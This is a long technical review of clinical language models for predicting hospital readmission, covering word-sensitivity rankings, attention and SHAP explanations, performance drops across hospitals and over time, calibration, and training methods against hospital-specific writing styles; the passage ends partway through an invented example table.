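At first the group replaced every occurrence of a word. Frequent words then looked important because replacing them changed more of the note, so the group switched to replacing only the first occurrence. The paper does not explain how the group fitted long notes into BioClinicalBERT's limit of 512 tokens. If they cut the notes there, a word that first appears after the cut would have a sensitivity of zero in that note, however much it matters for the patient.

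Swapping one word changed BioClinicalBERT's score only slightly. Of 11 words with published first-occurrence scores, "hypoglycemia" moved the score most, by 0.026 on average. "Fall" moved it by 0.021, "patient" by 0.005 and "vaccination" by 0.001. The group's cut-off for a flag was 0.35, so a typical one-word swap would change the flag only for patients whose scores were already close to 0.35.

The measure is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the predicted risk. A model that lowered the risk for every patient with dementia would have the same sensitivity to the word as one that raised it by the same amount. Such reversals occur in readmission models. *Hospital Re-Admission Prediction Using Named Entity Recognition and Explainable Machine Learning* used LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour around one patient with a simpler model, and found that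 "pain" pushed the prediction towards "not readmitted" for a patient who did return. That may reflect a real pattern, for instance if patients with pain tend to have less serious conditions, but a clinician would want to know about it.

### The ranks of 49 words

To compare the models with human judgement, Cao and colleagues chose 49 words with advice from professionals. Three clinicians rated each word from 1 to 5 for its importance in predicting readmission, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one ranking. They compared each model's ranking with the clinicians' using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.58 for BioClinicalBERT and 0.13 for the word-frequency model.

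Some of the ranks behind these figures are below. The clinicians' ranking has many ties.

| Word | Clinicians | BioClinicalBERT | Word-frequency model |
|---|---|---|---|
| chemotherapy | 1 | 15 | 25 |
| hypoglycemia | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| overdose | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| dementia | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| anticoagulation | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| diabetes | 13 | 39 | 24 |
| expired | 16 | 21 | 1 |
| refills | 26 | 9 | 19 |
| allergies | 32 | 12 | 46 |
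| aspirin | 32 | 13 | 6 |
| increase | 32 | 48 | 4 |

BioClinicalBERT's three top-ranked words are all plausible, but some of its lower ranks are harder to defend. "Refills" comes 9th and "allergies" 12th, far ahead of "diabetes" at 39th. "Allergies" is a heading near the top of almost every MIMIC-III summary, so its presence gives very little information about the patient. "Refills" comes from the printed medicine list and may indicate that the patient went home with new prescriptions rather than to a nursing facility. That would be a real signal, but it would depend on how one hospital prints its lists.

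Diabetes may affect the score even though the word "diabetes" ranks low. A diabetic patient's note usually also mentions insulin, glucose or "DM", and it may repeat "diabetes" several times, so replacing one word leaves the information in the note. "Overdose" has fewer substitutes, which could raise its rank even if the two conditions affected the score equally.

"Expired" ranks first in the word-frequency model. In a discharge summary it usually means that the patient died, and so cannot be readmitted. Cao and colleagues do not mention removing patients who died in hospital. Including them is a flaw in the cohort, because the word then predicts the label almost perfectly but is of no use to a nurse planning follow-up calls.

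BioClinicalBERT appears to use the same clue. When the group replaced every occurrence of "expired", BioClinicalBERT's score changed by 0.0189 and the word-frequency model's by 0.0190. The word ranks lower for BioClinicalBERT because many other words also change its score. The 0.0190 figure may be unreliable because it comes from an appendix table with an evident error. Ten of the table's 13 values for the word-frequency model repeat BioClinicalBERT's values to the sixth decimal, and they do not match the ranks printed beside them. "Cancer", for example, has the highest value but ranks seventh. The value for "expired" is one of the three that differ. The error does not affect the two rank correlations, which come from first-occurrence swaps.

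Those swaps are a poor test of the word-frequency model, because replacing one of several occurrences changes a word's tf-idf value only a little, and a decision tree's output stays the same unless a value crosses one of its thresholds. "Fall" changed this model's score by 0.0033, but the other ten words with published scores each changed it by less than 0.0005. "Arthritis" and "mother" have the same score to six decimals. Much of the model's ranking therefore depends on differences too small to matter for any patient, and it would correlate weakly with the clinicians' ranking even if the model used sensible words.

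### What agreement with three clinicians can prove

The difference between BioClinicalBERT's correlation of 0.58 and the word-frequency model's 0.13 is probably not due to chance in which words the group picked. If the 49 words were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.35 to 0.74 for BioClinicalBERT and −0.16 to 0.39 for the word-frequency model. But the group chose the words by hand, and a different list could give different correlations. Their list has many diseases and procedures but hardly any words about a patient's home life, such as whether someone lives alone.

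BioClinicalBERT's ranking of words agrees with the clinicians' ranking mainly among the words they rated highest. Among the top 25, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.55, which suggests that the overall correlation reflects more than an easy distinction between disease names and filler such as "tablet". Among the other 24, which include "refills", "allergies" and "aspirin", the correlation is only 0.16.

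The clinicians' ranking is a weak standard. The paper does not report how closely the three clinicians agreed. They rated words without seeing them in notes, although "fall" has different meanings in "admitted after a fall" and "no fall risk". Doctors are also not especially good at predicting readmission. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the median physician identified half of the patients who returned.

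The model could therefore agree with clinicians because it has learned the same associations, including any that are wrong. Where they disagree, the model may be relying on a spurious feature or, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, on a pattern people have overlooked. The ranking is most useful for finding words to investigate. For example, "Allergies" ranks 12th, which is a reason to remove the heading from every note and test the model again.

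Cao and colleagues also argue that agreement with clinicians indicates robustness. To check this, they applied both models, without further training, to 45,120 notes from all departments of NYU Langone, where 10.7% of stays led to a readmission.

| Model | Correlation with clinicians | AUROC, MIMIC-III | AUROC, NYU | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.58 | 0.700 | 0.633 | 0.067 |
| Word-frequency model | 0.13 | 0.715 | 0.605 | 0.110 |

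The word-frequency model scored better than BioClinicalBERT in Boston but worse in New York, where it lost about half of its advantage over guessing and BioClinicalBERT lost a third. With 45,120 notes, the reversal is unlikely to be sampling error, and it is useful evidence for a hospital choosing between these two models.

The result is much weaker evidence for the sensitivity measure, and even the group's description of it as a partial verification is generous. With only two models, a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the one that lost less performance. The models also differ in many other ways that could explain the result. BioClinicalBERT was pretrained on general text and biomedical papers, which may help it with terms that are rare in the Boston notes, whether or not its ranking resembles a clinician's. The word-frequency model learned only from the Boston notes. A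 proper test would take a few dozen models whose rankings correlate to different degrees with the clinicians' and check whether those with higher correlations lose less performance at a new hospital.

### Which parts of the notes carry the signal

In *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes*, Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues (2020) studied whole notes and sentences rather than single words. They trained models on all the notes from 46,968 MIMIC-III admissions, about 7% of which led to a readmission, and then gave them only selected parts of the test notes. Most of their results come from logistic regression on tf-idf values, because the notes of one stay average 11,135 tokens, far too many for a BERT model.

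Discharge summaries predicted readmission better than any other type of note, even when Hsu and colleagues shortened the notes in each comparison to the same length. Nursing notes came second, ahead of physicians' notes, radiology reports and ECG reports. A model trained only on discharge summaries had an AUPRC of 0.219, compared with 0.155 for one trained on all the notes, apparently because the other notes added more noise than information.

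The group next ranked the sentences in each summary by simple rules, such as their share of medical terms or their similarity to earlier notes from the same stay. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so a sentence unlike those in earlier notes may contain new information. A model trained on only the least similar fifth of each summary, or 6.8% of the text in all the notes, reached an AUPRC of 0.194. This was lower than the score of a model trained on whole summaries but higher than that of a model trained on all the notes.

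This matters for BioClinicalBERT because a fifth of an average summary is about 440 words and punctuation marks, close to the most the model accepts at once. Cutting a note at token 512 selects text by position, and Hsu's results suggest that selecting by content could work better. Hsu and colleagues also tried the ClinicalBERT of Alsentzer and colleagues on selected text, where it performed about as well as logistic regression and showed similar trends.

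One of their examples shows how much the selection can change a score. For a patient with heart failure who did return within 30 days, logistic regression gave these probabilities from three selections of the same summary, each 5% of its length:

| Sentences selected | Predicted probability of readmission |
|---|---|
| Most similar to earlier notes | 0.189 |
| Least similar to earlier notes | 0.291 |
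| Half of each | 0.620 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would have flagged the patient only when given the third selection. This is a single patient, and the model was trained on complete sets of notes, so short extracts were unfamiliar input. But any hospital that shortens notes to fit a model must similarly choose which text to keep for every patient.

Including some parts of a note can make predictions worse. Nazyrova, Chahed and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for medical text classification*, tested several BERT-type models on the discharge summaries of MIMIC-IV patients over 65. Removing the sections of laboratory results improved both accuracy and AUROC. The tokenizer splits entries such as "cTropnT-<0.01" into many meaningless pieces, which use up the token limit. These models probably could not use the results in that form, but the results may still be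 relevant, since a raised troponin can be important evidence of heart damage.

### Survivors with a high predicted risk of death

In *When BERT Fails*, Garcia-Agundez and Eickhoff (2022) looked for what misclassified patients had in common. They studied 1,362 MIMIC-III patients with one type of heart attack who had stayed longer than eight days, of whom 178 died. They predicted death, not readmission, from notes written in the first one to eight days. Without fine-tuning the language model, again one released by Alsentzer and colleagues, they trained a single layer on its vectors, one for each type of note on each day. They repeated the experiment 100 times with different training and test patients.

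About 318 of the survivors got a wrong prediction almost every time, with a very high predicted risk of death. Compared with the rest of the cohort:

- their stay was ten times as often itself a readmission
- they had eight times as many readmissions in the next 30 days
- they had more nursing notes, with different content
- they stayed 35% longer.

Garcia-Agundez and Eickhoff suggest that confounders in the notes, features that accompany both readmission and death, mislead the classifier. For example, the notes of patients who have been admitted repeatedly might resemble those of dying patients.

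The classifier is too weak to establish that. Using the first day's notes, it correctly classified 77% of the patients who died but only 45% of those who survived, and with eight days of notes the figure for survivors fell to 43%. Its overall accuracy on the first day was about 49%, whereas predicting survival for everyone would have been 87% accurate. Since it misclassifies more than half of survivors and their notes stay the same, it isn't surprising that it misclassifies some of them in every repetition.

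A simpler explanation is that patients who keep coming back are often very ill, so a high predicted risk of death may be a reasonable estimate even for someone who survived. Showing confounding would require removing the suspected passages, such as references to earlier admissions, and finding that the errors decrease. The two authors left the search for specific confounders to later work. Fine-tuning might also have removed some of the errors, because it lets the model adapt its vectors to the outcome.

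### Attention weights as explanations

Huang and colleagues offered a much quicker way to see which words ClinicalBERT's predictions depend on. Their paper shows the attention weights for one sentence about a patient with heart failure and sepsis. In the attention mechanism they chose, "acute" and "chronic" get high weights from all the other words. They write that a high weight between two tokens means that the interaction between those tokens predicts readmission.

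A high attention weight on a word does not establish that the risk score depends on that word. An attention weight is calculated from how well one token's query matches another's key, and neither the outcome nor the final risk score enters the formula. The model also produces attention weights before fine-tuning, when it has not been trained on any readmission labels. The weights must add up to 1, so some tokens get high weights even in a sentence with nothing relevant to readmission.

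A token's contribution to the score depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose "chronic" has a weight of 0.9 and a value that would move the final score by 0.01, while "sepsis" has a weight of 0.1 and a value that would move it by 0.5. Their contributions are 0.009 and 0.05, so "sepsis" contributes more despite its lower weight. In the real model, the result then passes through further layers. In later layers, the vector at the position of "chronic" also contains information from the rest of the passage, so a weight on it is no longer a weight on that word alone. The published figure shows only one of ClinicalBERT's 144 attention mechanisms.

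*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention explains predictions from clinical notes, including a readmission task from MIMIC-III. The models were older and simpler than BERT, with a single attention layer directly before the prediction, so attention was more likely to explain the output than it is in ClinicalBERT.

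The researchers first compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output would change after a tiny change to each word's vector. For the recurrent network, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.37 on the readmission task. They then changed only the weights. In most cases they could shuffle them, or search for a very different set, with almost no effect on the prediction. In one example the output moved from 0.694 to 0.699, although the highlighted words had changed. If two quite different sets of highlighted words go with the same score, neither set can be treated as the reason for it.

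The experiments followed the design of Jain and Wallace (2019) in *Attention is not Explanation*. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply published within months, objects that this argument requires an explanation to be the only possible one, and proposes other tests of whether the learned weights carry useful information. The objection is fair, because a prediction can have several valid explanations. But nobody has shown that the weights in Huang's picture affect ClinicalBERT's readmission score, so the picture remains unsupported. Attention may also do little to help the people who use a model. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, chose tasks where the weights agreed with other measures of importance, and still concluded from experiments with human participants that the weights were unsuitable as explanations.

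### Attribution methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly use SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. For each token, SHAP estimates the average change in the score when that token is added to different combinations of the other tokens. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.10 with neither of two words present, 0.15 with "heart" alone, 0.12 with "failure" alone and 0.30 with both. "Heart" adds 0.05 when it comes first and 0.18 when it comes second, an average of 0.115. "Failure" adds 0.02 or 0.15, an average of 0.085. The two averages add up to the full increase of 0.20. Swapping one word at a time would miss how the words share this increase, because it tests each word only with all the others in place.

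No study from these two years seems to attribute BioClinicalBERT's readmission scores to individual words in real notes. The closest is *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Bow and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT to predict whether a patient would go home the day after planned spine surgery. Words about discharge were repeatedly among the top contributors, even though the group had tried to use only notes available before the decision. When a surgeon's note includes "plan for discharge tomorrow", the model only repeats the surgeon's prediction.

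Cho and colleagues then masked words that were both in the top 1% by SHAP value and on a prepared list of discharge terms, and retrained the model. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85 and its recall from 68% to 57%, while its precision rose from 61% to 66%. The model therefore depended on these words less than their SHAP values suggested, presumably because other text contained much of the same information.

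Some of that text may have been another leak. For patients who left the day after surgery, the group used only notes from the day of surgery, but for patients who stayed longer it also allowed later notes, up to two days before discharge. A note from the second day after surgery could therefore appear only for a patient who had stayed longer. Masking would not remove that clue, or any other shortcut the group had not thought of beforehand, because the list of masked words covered only discharge terms.

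In *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction*, Patro, Subhadarsani and Badam (2026) applied SHAP to a readmission model that uses BioClinicalBERT. Their data had no real notes, so they generated short ones from each patient's coded record. They compressed BioClinicalBERT's 768 numbers for each note into 32 components and combined these with the coded data. Earlier use of hospital care had the greatest influence, but some text components were also among the top predictors.

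The invented notes could not add any information about the patient to the record, and the complete model had a slightly lower AUROC than the coded data alone (0.638 against 0.648). SHAP evidently attributed importance to the text for information that was available elsewhere. *A Reproducible Post-Valve-Replacement EHR Cohort for Comparative AI Studies*, which applied SHAP and a related method to readmission to intensive care, warns that when features overlap, the methods can spread importance among them without identifying the cause. Clinicians also could not check whether the components made sense, because they are not words.

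Large language models can generate explanations in sentences, which are easier to read but no easier to verify. *A Comparative Study of Structured and Narrative EHR Data for 30-Day Readmission* (2025) presents these explanations as a way for clinicians to understand predictions. In its example, the model predicted that a patient with an inflamed spinal cord would not be readmitted. The generated explanation was that the patient was stable and able to walk. This is sensible, but the study did not test whether the prediction would change if the note described the patient as unable to walk.

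Datta, Cui and colleagues, in *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* (2026), ran a test of this sort on MIMIC-III. They fed a language model's written reasoning into a second model together with the coded record. Without the reasoning, the second model's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.70, so its predictions depended on that text. The test doesn't show whether the text also describes how the language model arrived at its own prediction. Testing that would require changing the facts the text cites and checking whether the language model's prediction changes with them.

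## Tests at other hospitals and in later years

Researchers have rarely tested BioClinicalBERT's readmission scores outside the hospital that supplied the training notes. When Cao and colleagues ran such a test, the model's AUROC fell from 0.700 in Boston to 0.633 in New York. More detailed tests exist for NYUTron, which has the same architecture, and for models that use no text.

### What changes between hospitals and over time

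Hospitals treat different kinds of patients. A model fine-tuned on MIMIC-III's intensive-care stays, for example, is trained on few examples of people who came in for routine surgery.

Hospitals also differ in how their staff write notes. "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis in one department and mitral stenosis in another. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* that section headings vary from hospital to hospital. MIMIC-III has placeholders where a working hospital's notes have names. Note length varies even within one hospital system. Jiang and colleagues' totals for their labelled discharge notes work out to about 855 words per note in Manhattan and 1,260 in Brooklyn. A model that takes only the first 400 words therefore gets nearly half of an average Manhattan note but less than a third of an average Brooklyn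 one.

Doctors' writing habits do the most harm when they correlate with patients' illnesses. Hospitals often send patients with a given condition to the same few doctors, so a model trained on their notes can learn to associate a doctor's phrasing with the condition. Feder and colleagues imagine a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always writes down the readings. If everyone at the next hospital writes them down, the presence of a reading no longer helps identify patients with high blood pressure.

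All of this can also change within a single hospital, as departments revise their templates and staff come and go. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that readmission rates also vary, from 9.7% to 14.8% at four hospitals in the NYU Langone system. The rate in MIMIC-III is about 6%.

### Ranking and calibration can fail separately

Suppose a model gives accurate risks at a hospital where 14.8% of patients return, and then moves to one where 9.7% do. If the same things make patients more or less likely to return, and only the overall rate is lower, the model still ranks patients as well as before. But its scores are now too high. To correct them, one multiplies the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the two hospitals' odds:

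new odds = old odds × (0.097 / 0.903) / (0.148 / 0.852) = old odds × 0.62

A score of 0.30 has odds of 0.43. The corrected odds are 0.27, which is a risk of 21%.

The AUROC can also fall while calibration stays perfect. For example, a model might separate patients into two groups, with risks of 5% and 30%, and give every patient the correct risk. At a hospital with equal numbers of patients in each group, its AUROC is 0.72. At a hospital where 90% of patients are in the high-risk group, its AUROC is 0.56, because most patients have the same risk and the model cannot rank them against each other. A lower AUROC at a new site therefore does not prove that the model has learned something false.

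A spurious feature can damage both the ranking of patients and the accuracy of their scores. If a phrase that raised scores in Boston appears in half of New York's notes for no medical reason, the patients with that phrase in their notes move up the list and their scores are too high.

### Later notes at NYU Langone

Jiang and colleagues tested NYUTron on a random sample of discharge notes from the training period, which ended in May 2021, and on notes from June to December 2021. The AUROC fell from 0.841 on the random sample to 0.802 on the later notes, a loss of about 11% of NYUTron's advantage over guessing.

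Some of that gap may be due to overlap between the training data and the random sample rather than to time. NYUTron's pretraining text included many of the notes in the random sample, and the paper describes no step to keep all of a patient's notes on the same side of the random split. Overlap with the pretraining text can't explain the whole gap, though, because every other language model in the study also did worse on the later notes, including one with no pretraining, and so did the decision trees that used only the four LACE inputs.

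The group also tested whether AUROC would be lowest in July, when new doctors start their training and may write differently from their colleagues. Averaged over 2013 to 2021, July had the second-lowest AUROC and varied most from year to year. The group speculates that the new doctors' notes are responsible, but says it would need more years of data to verify this. That caution is justified, because any given month has a one in six chance of ranking in the bottom two by luck, and one month without an intake of new doctors had an even lower AUROC. The mix of patients also changes with the seasons, and the group itself calls the fluctuations minor.

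### Manhattan and Brooklyn

Jiang and colleagues studied the effect of location by comparing models at Tisch Hospital in Manhattan and NYU Langone's hospital in Brooklyn. They pretrained one model on Manhattan notes, one on Brooklyn notes and one on notes from all four hospitals in the system. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled notes from either Manhattan or Brooklyn and tested it at both hospitals, running each of the 12 combinations five times.

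Fine-tuning on the test hospital's own labelled notes gave a higher AUROC than fine-tuning on the other hospital's, whichever text the group had used for pretraining. The best combination at both sites was pretraining on notes from all four hospitals, followed by local fine-tuning.

In Brooklyn, a model trained on the hospital's own 113,275 labelled notes made better predictions than one trained on 296,519 from Manhattan, even though the Manhattan set was 2.6 times as large. The two hospitals belong to the same organisation, so the difference is probably larger when the labels come from an unrelated hospital.

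### The collapse at one of four hospitals

Rahman and colleagues took NYUTron's pretrained weights, renamed the model ClinicLLM and compared its readmission predictions at all four hospitals, which they do not name. They used history and physical notes instead of discharge notes. Doctors write history and physical notes at admission, so they contain nothing about how the stay went.

The group fine-tuned the model on 161,773 notes from all four hospitals together. It then tested the model on a random sample from the same period and on notes from July to December 2021, all from new patients. The overall AUROC was 0.769 on the random test and 0.736 on the later one. The later test gave these results by hospital:

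| Hospital | Training notes | Readmission rate | AUROC | AUPRC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 14.8% | 0.746 | 0.341 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 13.7% | 0.730 | 0.297 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 9.7% | 0.699 | 0.207 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 14.4% | 0.512 | 0.144 | 0.42 |

At Hospital 4 the model did about as well as random guessing, by both AUROC and AUPRC. Its AUPRC at Hospital 3 was also low, at 0.207, but random guessing there would give only 0.097. Relative to guessing, the model did nearly as well at Hospital 3 as at Hospital 1.

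Rahman and colleagues point out that the two hospitals with the weakest results supplied the fewest training notes. But a shortage of notes is unlikely to be the main reason for the collapse, because at the rates in the table, Hospital 4 contributed about 500 readmissions to the training data and Hospital 3 only about 440.

The site alone doesn't explain the drop at Hospital 4 either. On the random test, the same model had an AUROC of 0.709 there, almost the same as the 0.712 at Hospital 3. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If Hospital 4 supplied 2% of the test notes, as it did of the training notes, each test included about 430 of its notes and 60 readmissions. The margin of error would then be roughly ±0.08, much smaller than the 0.197 drop in AUROC.

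The later notes or the new patients at Hospital 4 must have been different in some way, but the study design can't separate the two. The random test may include patients whose other notes were in the training data, and the pretraining text probably contained many of the test notes, but the later test has neither advantage.

The group checked how familiar the wording was by measuring perplexity. The software hides each token in turn and records the probability that the model gives to the correct one:

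perplexity = exp(average of −log(probability of the correct token))

A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical token probability of one half, and a perplexity of 3 to one third. At Hospital 4 the median rose from 2.14 on the random test to 3.01 on the later one. At the other three hospitals it rose from between 2.29 and 2.41 to about 3 without any collapse in AUROC, so unfamiliar wording in general does not explain the collapse at Hospital 4. A change in a few decisive phrases still could, because a new heading near the top of each note, for example, would barely affect the average over all tokens.

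The paper also lists age, other illnesses and note length as factors in how well the model generalizes. The AUROC was lower for older and sicker patients, but the evidence about note length is indirect. The group sorted the notes into four clusters and trained a decision tree to tell them apart. The tree uses features that distinguish the clusters, and these features do not necessarily cause the model's errors.

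Calibration was poor everywhere. At Hospital 4, predicted and observed risks differed by 42 percentage points on average. Only 14.4% of the patients returned, so most of this error must be overestimation. If the predictions were too high throughout, they would average about 56%. The expected calibration error was already 20 percentage points on the random test, so distribution shift made the problem worse but did not create it.

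Jiang and colleagues say NYUTron was well calibrated on later discharge notes. However, they divided every score by the largest one before drawing the calibration curve, so the curve does not show whether the original scores were accurate.

### Local fine-tuning and other remedies

Rahman and colleagues tried three remedies. The table gives the AUROC on the later test, with the ECE in brackets.

| Hospital | Shared model | Local fine-tuning | Similar notes added | One model per cluster |
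|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.746 (0.21) | 0.740 (0.12) | Not tried | 0.700 (0.26) |
| 2 | 0.730 (0.22) | 0.732 (0.22) | Not tried | 0.665 (0.26) |
| 3 | 0.699 (0.27) | 0.716 (0.08) | 0.679 (0.28) | 0.703 (0.31) |
| 4 | 0.512 (0.42) | 0.572 (0.22) | 0.500 (0.44) | 0.505 (0.38) |

For local fine-tuning, the group started again from the pretrained model and used only one hospital's notes. Hospital 4 gained the most, and Hospital 1, which already dominated the shared training data, did slightly worse. Hospital 4's AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.572, which the paper gives as a gain of 11.74% relative to the starting value. The rise could be chance because the test included so few readmissions, and an AUROC of 0.572 is still too low to help much in deciding whom to call. Local fine-tuning had a larger effect on calibration. At Hospital 3, the average error in predicted risk fell from 27 percentage points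 to 8.

The second remedy was to give the two small hospitals extra training notes that resembled their own. The software turned each note into a vector and kept notes from elsewhere whose similarity to the hospital's own notes exceeded a threshold. The group based the threshold on how similar one patient's notes from different visits are. This threshold let in enough notes to expand each hospital's training set to more than 100,000, about two-thirds of the full set. The extra notes raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both hospitals on the random test but lowered it on the later test. A hospital that relied on the random test would have adopted a change that worsened its predictions for new patients.

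The third remedy, a separate model for each cluster of similar notes, lowered the AUROC at three of the four hospitals.

A hospital can also recalibrate a model without retraining it. The usual method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local outcomes:

log-odds of corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of original score

The first number moves all the risks up or down, and the second, *b*, spreads them out or pulls them together. As long as *b* is positive, the ranking stays the same. Recalibration estimates only these two numbers, so it needs far fewer labelled stays than fine-tuning. Rahman and colleagues did not try it. It might well have corrected much of the error at Hospital 3, where the ranking was reasonable. At Hospital 4, recalibrating the shared model would have given nearly everyone a risk of about 14%, which is correct on average but useless for choosing between patients.

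### Models that use no text

Models based on coded data also lose accuracy when used at other hospitals. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* (Carroll, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested three simple models from one children's hospital, both at that hospital a year later and at 47 others across the United States. Each model uses four to seven facts, such as earlier admissions, length of stay and main diagnosis.

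| Children | Home hospital, 2016–2018 | Home hospital, 2019 | Other hospitals, 2019: median (range) | Other hospitals with adequate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No admission in the past six months | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) | 9 of 47 |
| Admission in the past six months | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) | 3 of 47 |
| Under six months old | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.65 (0.53–0.74) | 9 of 47 |

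The models ranked children by risk about as well at a typical outside hospital as at the hospital where they were trained in the same year. Calibration transferred much less well, with predicted risks too low at some hospitals and too high at others. However, Carroll and colleagues used a strict test of whether the calibration line differed significantly from the ideal. With thousands of discharges per hospital, even a small deviation counts as statistically significant.

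The drop of about 0.11 at the home hospital is surprisingly large, since readmission rates there hardly changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that differences between virus seasons may have contributed. The method may also explain part of the drop. The models include an adjustment for each patient, and the group estimated those adjustments from the same data it used to compute the 2016–2018 scores. This could have inflated the early scores, and the adjustments don't help with predictions for a child who first arrives in 2019.

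Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, trained models on MIMIC-IV, which comes from Boston, and on data from the university hospital in Dresden, Germany, then tested each set on the other hospital's data. The models used 28 features, mostly vital signs and laboratory results, together with the length of stay, to predict a return to intensive care within 72 hours. The best model had an AUROC of only about 0.64 even on data from the hospital where it was trained. AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.10 when the Dresden models were tested on Boston data, and by 0.04 to 0.09 in the other direction. In each direction a simple model, either a decision tree or logistic regression, lost the least, and a more complex one lost the most.

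*AI-Driven Predictions of Readmission and Mortality for Improved Discharge Decisions* reports a higher AUROC (0.756 in external validation) for a model that doesn't use text. But its outcome combines readmission with death, and death is easier to predict. The best models in the Dresden exchange reached almost 0.90 for death in intensive care.

Numbers, like text, depend on how each hospital records them. In Dresden, staff apparently recorded room air as 21% oxygen for patients not on a ventilator, whereas nearly half of the Boston patients had no oxygen value at all. Bohlen and colleagues found that, as a result, a low oxygen value went with a higher predicted risk of death in the Boston models and a lower one in the Dresden models.

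The group also measured how much local data a hospital needs before outside data stop helping. With about 500 Dresden patients, logistic regression began to predict death better when trained on them alone than when the 55,832 Boston patients were added. Boosted decision trees, which are more complex, needed about 4,250 Dresden patients to reach that point. The results for readmission were similar.

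BioClinicalBERT lost less performance than the simpler word-frequency model in Cao and colleagues' test. The Dresden study included no language models, so it is not evidence that BioClinicalBERT, with its roughly 110 million weights, performs badly in new settings.

### Does text make the problem worse?

The most direct evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who observed that language models seemed more sensitive than the trees with LACE inputs to the change from random to later test notes. With only four inputs, the trees also have little room to learn local habits, good or bad. Even so, NYUTron's AUROC on the later notes was still about 0.05 higher than that of the LACE trees.

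Comparing losses across studies would not settle the question, because the patients, outcomes and methods were all different. The children's models lost about 0.11 in a year, and NYUTron lost 0.04 in a few months. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) says researchers have no standard protocol for measuring and reporting such losses. A fair test would score the same patients at two hospitals using notes alone, coded data alone, and both together.

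### Training against a hospital's style

Some researchers try to prevent the problem during training, by making the model less dependent on who wrote the note. Feder and colleagues add invented examples that represent the same patient's discharge summary as another caregiver would have written it. Their main method does this with vectors and not with actual text. To imagine how caregiver C would have summed up patient 1's stay, the software looks for a patient 2 with similar medicines and laboratory results, whose summary C did write. It then computes

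imagined summary = patient 1's earlier note + (patient 2's summary − patient 2's earlier note)

The difference in brackets stands for what caregiver C adds between the earlier note and the summary. Training on many such examples weakens the link between a caregiver's style and the patients' conditions.

The group trained on MIMIC-III and tested on notes that it treats as coming from outside hospitals. On these notes, the method raised precision by more than seven percentage points and recall by more than eight, compared with ordinary training. It did not help on notes like those in the training data. The group did not test readmission, however. These results are for finding medical conditions mentioned in the text, and the group's other tests were on recognizing note sections and patients' demographic traits.

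The method may transfer poorly to readmission because it assumes that the caregiver affects the wording of a note but not the outcome. That is reasonable for finding a diagnosis in a note. But doctors differ in how early they send patients home and how much follow-up they arrange, and both can affect whether a patient returns. A model trained to disregard who the doctor is would also miss the effect of these differences.

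*Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested readmission prediction. A small medical model marked the terms in MIMIC-III notes that must not change, and a large language model then rewrote the notes. This preserved 79% of the medical terms, compared with 47% for a prompt based on the method of Feder and colleagues, which asked the model to change only the writing style but did not mark any terms. The 47% figure does not apply to the vector method, which produces no text.

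A BERT model's accuracy in predicting readmission rose from 0.721 to 0.757 when the marked rewrites were added to its training data. Accuracy was 0.736 with plain rephrasing and 0.730 with the style prompt. The gain is uncertain because the result without rewrites has a standard error of 0.03. Cho, Zhang and colleagues took all their readmission notes from MIMIC-III, so these results do not show how the model would perform at a second hospital.

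Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, penalise the model for encoding the patient's hospital in its internal vectors. During training, a second classifier tries to identify the hospital from a patient's vector, and the main model learns to predict outcomes while making that classifier fail. Another penalty favours vectors from which the same simple formula predicts outcomes at every hospital. When the model was trained on data from three hospital systems and tested at a fourth, the AUROC rose from 0.819 to 0.842 and the ECE fell from 0.055 to 0.039.

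These figures cover three tasks, and the paper does not report readmission separately. It also does not name the hospital systems or give any results for clinical notes. The method, much like that of Feder and colleagues, assumes that local practice affects the record but not the outcome. This assumption is just as doubtful for readmission.

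## Errors by patient group and department

A model can work less well for some groups of patients than for others in three ways, even at the hospital where it works best. It can rank patients less accurately within one group, which gives that group a lower AUROC. It can be calibrated differently across groups, so that a score of 0.30 may correspond to a 30% risk in one group and a 15% risk in another. It can also have lower recall for one group at the hospital's cut-off, so a larger share of that group's returning patients get no follow-up call.

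The four groups below are invented. Each has 100 patients, the model gives only two different scores within a group, and the hospital calls everyone with a score above 0.30.

| Group | Lower score | Higher score | AUROC | ECE | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 patients at 0.10, 5 return | 50 patients at 0.40, 20 return | 0.70 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 80 patients at 0.10, 8 return | 20 patients at 0.40, 8 return | 0.68 | 0 | 50% |
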